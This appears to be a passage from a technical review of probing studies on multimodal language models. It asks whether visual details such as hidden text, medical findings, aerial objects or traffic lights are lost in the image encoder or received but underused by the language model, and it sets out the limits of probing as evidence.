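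When text is less legible, its content is mostly lost earlier, in the encoder. *When MLLMs miss what humans read* (2026) tests text hidden inside pictures, which people can make out by squinting. Probes on the encoder of Qwen3.5-9B detected whether a picture contained hidden text with an AUC of 0.956 to 0.981. Identifying the individual characters was much harder, with a best AUC of 0.718 for Chinese and 0.612 for Latin letters. The encoder therefore captures the presence of text but little of its content. A probe that only detected text would have suggested that the language model was ignoring good information, and a probe that only distinguished X-rays from road scenes would mislead in the same way.

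### Aerial photographs and road scenes

These probe results come from everyday photographs, medical scans, charts and pictures of text. For remote sensing and driving, the evidence is indirect.

InstructBLIP could easily lose small objects before they reach the language model, because one patch of the New York photograph spans about the length of a car and the Q-Former then condenses the patches. Early loss is less likely in LLaVA-NeXT, which has finer patches and passes on a vector for each. LLaVA-NeXT scores higher on remote sensing, but the two assistants differ in too many other ways to tell whether less early loss is the reason.

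The probing method in *Encoded but Unused* could test part of this. Veikherman and colleagues say it extends to questions about whether an object is present, which would include whether an aerial photograph shows a road. Counting buildings is harder because the probe would have to separate one building from the next. For driving, the colour of a traffic light is the kind of attribute the method handles, but a question about why a car is braking also requires knowledge of traffic. Running the probe on the encoder's output as well as inside the language model would then distinguish information lost before the language model from information the model receives but underuses.

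### Why a readable feature may still be unusable

A probe has an advantage over the language model because it is trained only to find one detail, using labelled examples. Tartaglini and colleagues note that a probe may rely on features that the model ignores or uses for something else. For example, a probe for pneumonia on X-rays might succeed by recognising the style of one hospital's scanner, a cue that an assistant would be right to ignore.

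Information in the image vectors can also be usable by one model but not another. Takishita and colleagues found that CLIP's own text encoder identified animal parts poorly from these vectors, while LLaVA, which uses the same image encoder, identified them well. In the medical assistants, the probe's accuracy sometimes dropped sharply at the language model's first layer and then recovered in later layers. The diagnostic information must still have been present at the first layer, since later layers have no other source for it.

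Timing is another obstacle, because the last token has to collect a detail from the image tokens while enough layers remain to turn it into an answer. In Qwen2.5-VL, evidence for colour rose sharply only near the end of the network. The probe in *Encoded but Unused* combines all layers, so it may count evidence that became readable too late to affect the answer. Vo and colleagues cite two studies that found this problem with factual recall, where the model recognised a person or place only after the layers that recall facts about it. The number of layers left to use a detail also differs between models. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) found that information from text in images had its greatest effect about halfway through the language model in Qwen3-VL, but in the first quarter in Phi-4 and InternVL3.5.

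Different kinds of visual information can also interfere with one another. In the same study, removing the signal for written text from one Qwen3-VL model improved its counting by up to 6.9 points. A model that used every readable feature for every question might therefore do worse.

A failed probe is also inconclusive, because a larger classifier or one trained on more examples might extract the detail. Even a successful probe does not identify which neurons carry the information. Armstrong and colleagues could identify a question's school subject from vectors in models that had no neurons devoted to a single subject, and the same may be true of a fracture or a road. Showing that a language model ignores a detail also requires changing only that detail in its vectors and checking whether the answer changes.
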